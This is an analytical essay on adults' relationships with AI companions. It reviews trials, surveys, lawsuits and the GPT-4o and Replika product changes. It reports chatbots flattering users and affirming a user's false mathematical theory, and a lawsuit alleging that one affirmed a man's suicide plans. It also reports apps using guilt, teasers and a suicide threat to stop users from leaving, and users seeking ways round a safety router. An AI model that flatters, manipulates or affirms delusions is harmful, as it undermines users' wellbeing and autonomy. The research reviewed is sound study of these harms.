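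None of this measurably affected wellbeing. On a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary), with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. Loneliness and social connection did not differ reliably either. So for brief daily use in the general population, extra warmth seems to create attachment without making the average person better or worse off.

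Discussing personal matters rather than politics for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a second trial who talked to the AI only once, those who discussed politics for a month had improved, while those who discussed personal matters were about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, although people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

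Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which they treat as a possible early sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. There was about one extra case for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm version of the chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm", but the harm here is a pattern of feelings about a chatbot, not a diagnosed addiction.

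An AI's agreement may matter as much as its warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI every other day. People whose AI consistently took their side were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people whose AI stayed neutral (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They did not spend less time with other people, and they felt about as well understood by them as before. The researchers' analysis suggests that human company became less satisfying because the AI now came close to matching it. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the finding needs to be replicated.

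In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 55% most wanted to keep using the flattering one. People may therefore choose a style of AI that slightly lowers their satisfaction with their friends, and they are unlikely to notice an effect that small.

All these trials gave chatbots to people who might never have looked for one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only the people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Trials on the general population may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot offers people who want one.

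Shi and colleagues also found that talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had wanted it the first time. In data collected over 28 days from 981 ChatGPT users, preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Using AI can thus partly cause a preference for it, which complicates Mill's argument that a voluntary choice shows what suits a person.

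### Studies that find less loneliness

The best-supported benefit is short-term relief. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each conversation. Ratings averaged 36.6 before a conversation and about 7.6 points lower afterwards, a fall of roughly a fifth. The chatbot helped more than participants had expected.

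Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it did in the comparison group too. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the study's daily check-ins as caring. The gradual decline therefore can't all be due to the chatbot, and a week is too short to show whether the relief lasts.

The benefit of an AI companion depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, reports that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it covers, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. However, the people with human partners had briefly met them face to face, which may have given them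 an advantage. Texting a friend is probably better for someone who can easily do so, but for someone alone at three in the morning, the realistic alternative is closer to watching YouTube.

The review also describes a six-week study in which college students who received a companion app ended with better general wellbeing than those who did not. The app was designed to improve wellbeing, so the result provides little evidence about how an app designed for romance would affect its users.

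People in AI relationships often report larger benefits than the trials find. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, most participants thought the relationship had been good for them. Some who were in therapy used their companion for support between sessions. One of them preferred his companion to a former therapist because some AI companions would simply listen, while the therapist kept giving him advice and asking whether he had tried it.

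Interviews like these can't measure an effect, and people who have had a bad experience may be less willing to take part. But the interviews do record benefits that a loneliness questionnaire could easily miss, such as a man finally feeling listened to, which is a gain even if his loneliness score stays the same.

### A year with companions and two weeks without AI

Much of the concern about AI companions is about years of use, but most trials last less than a month. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who talked to chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still be doing so a year later, and had come to use chatbots more for companionship. People heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others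 had lower wellbeing.

This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the links were weak. The indirect association between engagement and wellbeing, through time spent with others, was only about 0.02 SD. Engagement at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The researchers also measured time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so low wellbeing might have led people to withdraw from friends and talk to chatbots, rather than the reverse. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not take part in the follow-up.

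*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested displacement more directly by paying people to stop using AI. The study randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and that group was still 0.16 SD less lonely two weeks after the study ended. Its members also saw more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change measurably.

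The result has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference and got similar results.

However, the trial mostly covered non-emotional use. Some 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some people in the two-week group said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. If people become lonelier because they take everyday questions to ChatGPT instead of to people they know, a limit on romantic chat will not help them. The trial also doesn't show what would happen to someone who gave up an AI partner, since few participants can have had one.

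### When reliance becomes harmful

Researchers disagree about when attachment to a chatbot becomes a problem. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define "reliance" as turning to an AI for emotional support, which they do not consider harmful in itself, and "overreliance" as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They looked for 14 related behaviours in 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, and separately recorded any harm linked to the AI relationship.

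At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but harm was visible in only 10.5%, or about 12 of them. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for instance by asking it about its life as a spy. The most frequent was sharing details of one's private life. Many people would call these behaviours ordinary uses of a companion app, so the 63% figure does not mean most users are in trouble. More worrying behaviours were rare, with five people indicating that they didn't need to talk to anyone else and one showing signs of returning compulsively.

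The harms ranged from anger and sadness to one divorce. Some overlap with overreliance itself, because Nguyen and colleagues counted "dependency" as a harm and found it in six histories. The 10.5% figure could be too low, since a chat history rarely shows whether someone has lost a job or stopped seeing friends. As in the ChatGPT data, a few people accounted for much of the overreliance, with five histories containing 61% of the messages that showed it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that companies should respond to repeated and combined signs, not to a single affectionate message.

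### How many people are heavily attached

The estimate that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show potentially heightened emotional attachment comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million that same month, October 2025. The calculation is:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

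OpenAI worked with clinicians to define concerning attachment, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It then estimated how often signs of this appear in real conversations. The estimate counts people whose messages fit the definition, but OpenAI did not interview them or find out whether they had stopped seeing their friends.

OpenAI also warns that detecting something so rare produces false positives. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, that would be about 800,000 people a week, or two-thirds of the estimated 1.2 million. OpenAI does not publish the detector's error rate. The true number could also be higher, because the system misses some cases and the estimate leaves out everyone who uses companion apps instead.

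The same document gives a separate figure for suicide, also 0.15%. About 1.2 million weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This group partly overlaps with the previous one, but OpenAI defined them differently. A third estimate is that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These estimates show how often someone talking to ChatGPT may be at risk, but none shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people were presumably unwell before they opened the app, and some may have turned to it because they were.

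### Two adult cases

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. In August 2025, The New York Times reported that he then spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to the chatbot and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He had no history of mental illness. He repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT assured him it was. He gave up the belief after another chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him it was almost certainly false.

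Brooks sued OpenAI in a California state court in November 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT manipulated him into delusions and caused him financial, reputational and emotional harm.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas who died by suicide in July 2025, sued OpenAI in California. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from his family and affirmed his plans during an hours-long conversation before his death. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. The complaint gives only one side's account and does not establish that ChatGPT caused the death.

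Single cases like these can show that something is possible and how it happened. Brooks's transcript records what the chatbot told him and when. He became more convinced as it kept reassuring him and stopped believing when another system contradicted it, which is fairly good evidence that the reassurance contributed to his belief. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations" and says it is trying to improve safeguards in long conversations.

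But a single case can't show how often such things happen, or what would have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot's effect is especially hard to isolate in a suicide, which usually has several causes. Among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to it, and many of them will have talked to it beforehand. Someone may also have decided to stay alive after talking to a chatbot, but that person has no reason to sue and will rarely make the news.

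The two cases also support different restrictions. Brooks did not go to ChatGPT for comfort or romance, so a ban on AI partners would not have protected him. A chatbot that disagreed with him, or a system that detected he had been talking for most of the day, might have. If the allegations about Shamblin are true, the chatbot responded badly to someone in danger, and a company can correct that without limiting emotional conversations in general.

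### Who is most at risk and who benefits

Several groups seem to be at greater risk than the average user, though the evidence is mostly correlational. Heavy users do worse in most studies that measure use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people with a strong tendency to become attached to others and people who avoid their own emotions were lonelier at the end of the month. People who had already used companion chatbots became more dependent. People prone to psychosis or mania may be at particular risk from a chatbot that agrees with them, although the trials were not designed to test this.

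The effects are hardest to assess for isolated people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites research linking intensive use and frequent self-disclosure to lower wellbeing, particularly among people who lacked support offline. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites similar evidence, but also describes companions as "highly useful for isolated individuals" because they are always available and make people feel heard. Both could be true if a chatbot makes a lonely evening easier but also makes the person less likely to go out the next day, or if it helps some isolated people and harms others.

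The people who seem to benefit most already wanted to talk to an AI, fear being judged by other people, or need support when nobody is available. Many of them are also in the groups at risk, so a company that withdrew emotional features from everyone who seemed lonely would be withdrawing them from many of the people those features help.

It is also unclear whether a colder chatbot would be safer for vulnerable people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who were already dependent on chatbots ended up less dependent with the expressive voice than with text. Heavy users of the neutral voice saw less of other people than heavy users of text did. Personal conversations reduced dependence among people who were highly dependent at the start, but reduced contact with others among people who had little at the start. In the UK trial, 16% of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version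 felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Average effects can hide differences like these. If a chatbot raised wellbeing by 0.5 SD for one user in ten, lowered it by 0.5 SD for another one in ten, and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be zero. The near-zero result in the UK trial is equally compatible with a split like this and with almost nobody being affected.

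Averages are most useful for decisions that someone has to make for everybody. A company has to set a default level of warmth, for example, and the UK trial suggests that a warmer default will make users more attached without improving their wellbeing. That is a good reason not to make the default as warm as possible.

Average effects are much weaker grounds for taking an option away from adults who have chosen it. Even by the trial's most worrying figure, about ten in 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot did not develop signs of dependence because of it. The month-long trials also recruited mainly from the general population, not from people who already had an AI partner. A ban on AI partners would affect those people most, and nobody has yet run a large trial to test whether they would be better off without their AI partners.

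## Do adults choose these attachments freely?

A soft paternalist may interfere with an adult's AI relationship only if something is wrong with the choice to have it. The user might misunderstand what the chatbot is, the app might be manipulating them, they might be unable to stop, or they might be in no condition to decide. By Feinberg's standard, a choice can have some of these flaws and still be voluntary enough for what is at stake.

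### False belief

Most people who fall for a chatbot seem to know it is a machine. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a 22-year-old man describes sending his ChatGPT girlfriend photos of the terrible staff meals at his job. It replied that it wished it could cook for him. He knew it was virtual but said "I still feel that she exists", and such replies moved him deeply.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, explain users' strong feelings toward chatbots by comparing chatbots with fiction. They draw on philosopher Kendall Walton's argument that people engage with stories much as children play make-believe. A child playing doctor uses a cup as a stethoscope, and a novel likewise gives readers something to imagine with. Someone watching a horror film can fear its snakes without believing that any are nearby. On this account, the chatbot's text is a prop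 like the cup, and the user imagines that a loving person wrote it. Strong feelings would then not show that the user is confused, just as crying over a novel doesn't show that the reader thinks the heroine existed.

But unlike a novelist, a chatbot company can watch a user's story unfold and change it at any time. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, the 1774 novel that people linked to suicides among young men, he could change it only by issuing a new edition. A chatbot's story also has no fixed ending. It responds to the user, includes their real job and family, and appears in a window that looks just like a text conversation with a friend. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and presume that companies make it leaky on purpose, for commercial reasons.

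Some users seem to stop pretending. A 23-year-old woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* asked her companion whether it would recognize her if it came into the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me". *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes a group of strongly attached users. In over half the cases, they explicitly called the relationship real, not role-play. They may have meant that Claude loved them, or only that the relationship mattered to them.

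If the fiction account is right, people should also part from chatbots easily. Krueger and Roberts (2024) defended an earlier version of the account in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*. Roberts has since argued that make-believe explains why people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. That may be true of casual users, but a young woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had decided to delete Replika after an exam, and its farewell made her "second-guess everything".

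A user can also know that a chatbot is software and still be wrong about the relationship. In *What should we do about chatbots*, a comment for the University of Oxford, Edward Harcourt (2025) argues that people who use pornography surely know they are not in a real relationship, while many chatbot users seem unable to see how one-dimensional their relationship is. He proposes education as the remedy, which leaves the choice with the user.

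Some of these beliefs are plain mistakes, such as thinking that a woman is typing the replies, and one sentence from the operator may be enough to correct them. Others concern open questions, such as whether an AI could have feelings, which philosophers still debate. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. A company may disagree with those adults, but it can't treat their view on an open question as proof that they are unable to choose.

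### Manipulation

*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) treats the comparison with fiction as useful but argues that it does not settle the worries about dependence and exploitation, because knowing that something is fiction does not protect a person from being manipulated by it.

The best evidence of manipulation concerns how apps respond when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges of messages. They collected 1,200 replies to these goodbyes, 200 from each app, and two people judged whether each one was manipulative.

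"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" examined how six companion apps replied when users said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation. It produced no manipulative replies, which lowers the overall share to 31% and shows that a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

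The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye, then received at random either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. In another, 1,137 adults only read such an exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
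|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. Their reason for staying was curiosity or, when the reply was pushy, anger, not enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after their goodbye, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one person whose AI companion had tried to restrain them offered to come back after eight that evening.

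The effects are small in absolute terms. The most effective reply kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer than the neutral one, and these were paid participants who had just started using the chatbot. So the experiment shows that an app can briefly keep people chatting after they say they want to leave, but not that manipulation creates the attachment or keeps anyone in a relationship for years.

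The last column of the table is more troubling. Guilt and force put people off, so a company has some commercial reason to remove them. The teaser held people longest and did not make them any keener to quit, so customers can't be relied on to leave because of it. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the same research, curiosity has less pull on people who notice that the reply is meant to manipulate them, which gives them a partial defence.

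*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, from September 2026, examines AI relationships that lasted months or years, using interviews with 16 young adults and chat excerpts from 13 of them. Companions ended nearly every turn with another question. One repeatedly accused a woman of not really loving it, however often she swore that she did. Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. When a 21-year-old woman tried to leave a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, it replied that it would kill itself. She left, but she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

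Six of the 16 participants had ended their relationships, so these tactics don't stop everyone from leaving. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their AI partners, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. But a screenshot of an AI partner threatening suicide is strong evidence that these products can behave this way.

Some people want a possessive partner and consent to having one. Ayrin, a 28-year-old whom Voinea and colleagues discuss, instructed ChatGPT to be "dominant, possessive, and protective yet sweet and naughty", so a jealous reply to her goodbye might be exactly what she asked for. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have been in character. But the woman who received it did not know the book and had not asked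 for a threat like that. A clingy reply is manipulative when it works against a user's sincerely expressed wish to leave, and an app can respect that wish by dropping the role.

### Addiction and attachment

A person might know all the facts, face no manipulation, and still be unable to stop. Researchers often look for six features of behavioural addiction, which *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) lists:

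- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's life.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to change how they feel.
- **Tolerance:** they need more of it to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** they feel bad without it.
- **Conflict:** it damages their relationships, work or other interests.
- **Relapse:** they try to stop and go back.

A newly engaged couple would show several signs of addiction, because they think about each other constantly, feel better together and are miserable apart. Conflict and relapse are better signs for telling addiction from love. The clearest sign of addiction is that someone wants on reflection to stop or cut down, tries to, and fails, while the habit damages something they care about. One paper repeats other researchers' warning that heavy use of a technology is not harmful unless it causes distress or impairment.

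Current measures often fail to separate attachment from addiction. For *Frictionless Love* (2026), researchers had a language model label users' accounts of their companions with six signs of addiction, including "Dependency (Attachment to Chatbot)" and using the companion for comfort. A study that counts these as symptoms will classify ordinary affection as addiction. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measures withdrawal partly by whether people could see themselves "feeling bad" if they couldn't use their companion for some time. Most happily married people would say the same about their spouse. The study's tolerance item, about needing more and more use to get the same pleasure, is better because few people describe love that way.

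Questionnaires can also wrongly classify enthusiastic users as dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares how dependent and non-dependent young adults answered the items on several existing scales. The typical person in each group gave the lowest answer, 1, to the statement that they could not bear to lose access to chatbots, but the groups differed on whether they would like to use chatbots in their job. Someone could therefore score high on such a scale mainly because they find ChatGPT useful at work.

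*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) reject the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" for lack of solid evidence. The psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu (2026) is more open to the idea in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. Vasiliu does not propose a new diagnosis, but thinks that emotional attachment and instant reward may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people.

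Some people probably use AI companions compulsively, though nobody can yet say how many. A 20-year-old in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* decided to leave the app Kindroid but couldn't stick to it, because the characters moved and talked so realistically. He also said that his companion understood his autism, helped his mental health and was well worth the $40 he paid. He may have been relapsing, or he may have changed his mind for good reasons. An outsider would struggle to tell which even with his full chat history, and a company could not tell from a usage figure alone.

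### Deference and impaired capacity

A subtler worry is that people hand their judgement over to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that includes two Anthropic researchers, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The researchers checked the ratings against human ones, and over 95% fell within one level on a four-level scale. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone:

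1. It could distort the user's beliefs about reality, for instance by confirming that relatives are spying on them.
2. It could replace the user's values, by telling them who is right and what they deserve.
3. It could take over the user's actions, by writing messages to a partner that the user sends word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate of moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds reached about 8%. These figures mostly describe potential, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates. Some users who had sent messages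 that Claude wrote for them came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, to find out whether users liked such conversations. Conversations with the potential to disempower got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. That low share partly reflects the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. They also did not follow the same people over time. More tellingly, users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. A person who doesn't know they have been misled has no reason to complain, so satisfaction is poor evidence that a choice was well informed.

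Deference is not a defect in itself, as Sharma and colleagues note. People defer to doctors, and some adults willingly enter relationships in which the other person has authority. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, and some of those conversations were sexual or playful role-play. A man who asks Claude what to text his girlfriend might otherwise have asked his brother. Deference becomes a problem when Claude's answer replaces a judgement he would have wanted to make himself.

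Impaired capacity is more serious. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which the researchers define as a state, such as an acute crisis, that severely compromises a person's capacity. They argue that in a crisis immediate safety should come before the user's empowerment. But their wider category of vulnerability also includes isolation and major life changes, neither of which makes an adult incompetent. A widow may be unfit to decide whether to sell her house the week after the funeral and still be able to decide whether to talk to a person or an AI.

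### Love, advertising and religion

Defenders of AI relationships can reply that outside influences shape every desire. Lovers change what we want, advertisers try to, and religions teach children what to love before they are old enough to object. If outside influence made a choice unfree, nobody would ever have made a free one. A strong attraction also doesn't have to be sinister. *In defense of chatbot romance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that part of what people call addictive in chatbots is that they are supportive and will discuss anything.

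The reply is right that influence alone does not invalidate a choice, but it is a much weaker defence of particular tactics, because people don't accept those tactics from lovers or advertisers either. Most people would call it abuse if a boyfriend threatened suicide whenever his partner tried to leave. Some dating services have drawn people back with teasers such as "someone likes you". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes how Match Group, which used this "fake love" practice, came under a permanent US Federal Trade Commission order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires easier cancellation. The order left adults free to use the company's apps.

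A chatbot also differs from a human lover in who benefits from the attachment. A human partner who asks for more of your time usually wants to be with you, while a companion chatbot's requests for attention serve a company that can read the transcripts and adjust the product for millions of people at once. Advertising is a closer comparison, but an advertisement lacks a chatbot's memory of your personal details.

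One way to separate ordinary influence from manipulation is to ask whether people would still accept it once they knew how it worked. Yun and colleagues tried something similar with Day, a companion they built. For a month, 22 adults chatted with it without knowing that it had a goal for each conversation. The researchers then revealed the goals and the profiles Day had built of its users. Some people felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. The same influence can therefore be acceptable to one adult and not to another, which is a reason to let people find out how their companion works. Yun and colleagues recommend making this information available on demand, so that it does not spoil the illusion for those who prefer to keep it.

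### When to change the product and when to restrict the user

When an app manipulates its users, a government or company has good reason to change the app but no reason to restrict the users, who are the victims. An app should accept a sincere goodbye. It should not charge people to end a quarrel it started, or claim to be alive and suffering outside an agreed role-play. Ending these manipulative practices takes nothing from an adult who wants an AI partner.

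Other product changes are in effect restrictions. Voinea and colleagues suggest removing first-person language from chatbots and limiting their memory to reduce attachment. Both changes would probably work, but they would also spoil the fiction for Ayrin, who told an interviewer that she didn't believe her chatbot boyfriend was real. They also propose making the fiction more obvious, which would address the false belief that a chatbot is real without interfering with the relationship.

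A plain false belief can justify a pause when the stakes are high, as when a man has booked a flight to meet a woman who does not exist. The pause should end once he understands. When users defer to an AI's judgment, the AI should respond better, for example by asking what they want from their marriage before telling them to leave it. Companies may need outside pressure to make that change, since users tend to reward worse responses.

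Someone who cannot stop would be the strongest candidate for a lasting restriction. But current scales for compulsive use cannot reliably distinguish that person from someone in love, so for now the only defensible lasting limits are those users set for themselves. Impaired capacity is the one defect in a user's choice that clearly justifies overriding it. If a man in a suicidal crisis wants his AI girlfriend to promise that they will be together after his death, the operator should refuse. That refusal should last as long as the crisis does, and it gives the operator no authority over whom he talks to afterward.

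## What happens to adults when a companion is changed or withdrawn?

When a company changes its chatbot, the change affects all users at once, including people who have confided in the old version for years, whereas a limit that users set for themselves affects only those who wanted it. Two such company changes are unusually well documented because thousands of users described them publicly as they happened. Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days for paying users, and withdrew it permanently in February 2026.

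### Replika in 2023

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors. Luka then switched off erotic role-play. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that adult subscribers far from Italy also lost the feature, and that some experienced the sudden refusals as romantic rejection. In March, Luka restored the old version for users who had joined before February. Italy fined the company 5 million euros in 2025 and still bans the app.

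*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their changed companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". An earlier study of the same event, which Lai (2026) cites in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that users treated the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company.

Julian De Freitas, who led the experiments on manipulative goodbyes, later measured the reaction with colleagues in a study that Boles describes. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each. On the Replika forum, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. About a fifth of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

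De Freitas points out that those words are not a diagnosis. People who post on a Replika forum are also probably more devoted than the average user, and the update may have drawn in people who post only when they are angry. The figures therefore describe the mood of a forum and can't show what share of Replika's users suffered. But the negative share nearly tripled around the time of the update, and that rise is hard to explain without it.

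### GPT-4o's removal and return

GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024, owed part of its appeal to how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the ones they preferred, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. People prefer agreement, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update because it flattered users too heavily.

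On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users. On the ChatGPT forum that De Freitas and colleagues studied, negative posts rose from 20% to 33%, a smaller jump than Replika's. This is consistent with many people on a ChatGPT forum using ChatGPT for work.

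### Safety routing

GPT-4o's return did not fully restore what its users had lost. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a router that would send some sensitive conversations to a more deliberate reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) sets out this timeline.

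Routing could make a user's AI partner disappear halfway through a confession and return a few messages later. In posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read, users described companions "trapped behind the Safety Layer". Many saw the companion as intact but held captive by the company, so they asked one another how to get round the restriction. Users who experience a safeguard this way may learn to hide their distress to avoid triggering it.

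The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's router reacted to almost any personal language, not just to signs of danger, and that disabled users avoided ChatGPT during crises to escape it. In the movement's survey of 604 people, 79% of those who relied on GPT-4o as an accessibility aid reported that it became harder or impossible to use after routing began, and 75% of users reported more human connection thanks to GPT-4o.

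These respondents chose to answer a survey run by a campaign to save the model, so the percentages are weak evidence about other users. The press release also reports its figure on therapists' approval inconsistently, attributing it first to all surveyed users and later only to those with accessibility needs. The survey is still useful for identifying a complaint that OpenAI could check, because the company can see how often the router activates and what the user wrote just before.

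### Retirement in February 2026

In October 2025, Altman said that GPT-4o was a model "some users really love" but that it was also harming some users. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for the time being. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day.

OpenAI (2026) gave practical reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm, that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI also endorsed "treating adults like adults" and promised progress on an adult version of ChatGPT, but it dropped that version in March.

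The 0.1% figure represents many people, and it understates how common GPT-4o use was among those who could select it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts it at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could select GPT-4o, and they had to find it in a submenu for each new chat. The #keep4o movement rightly objects that OpenAI counted hundreds of millions of people who could not have chosen the model. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. That is still a small minority, and a company need not maintain a product forever for 2% of its customers.

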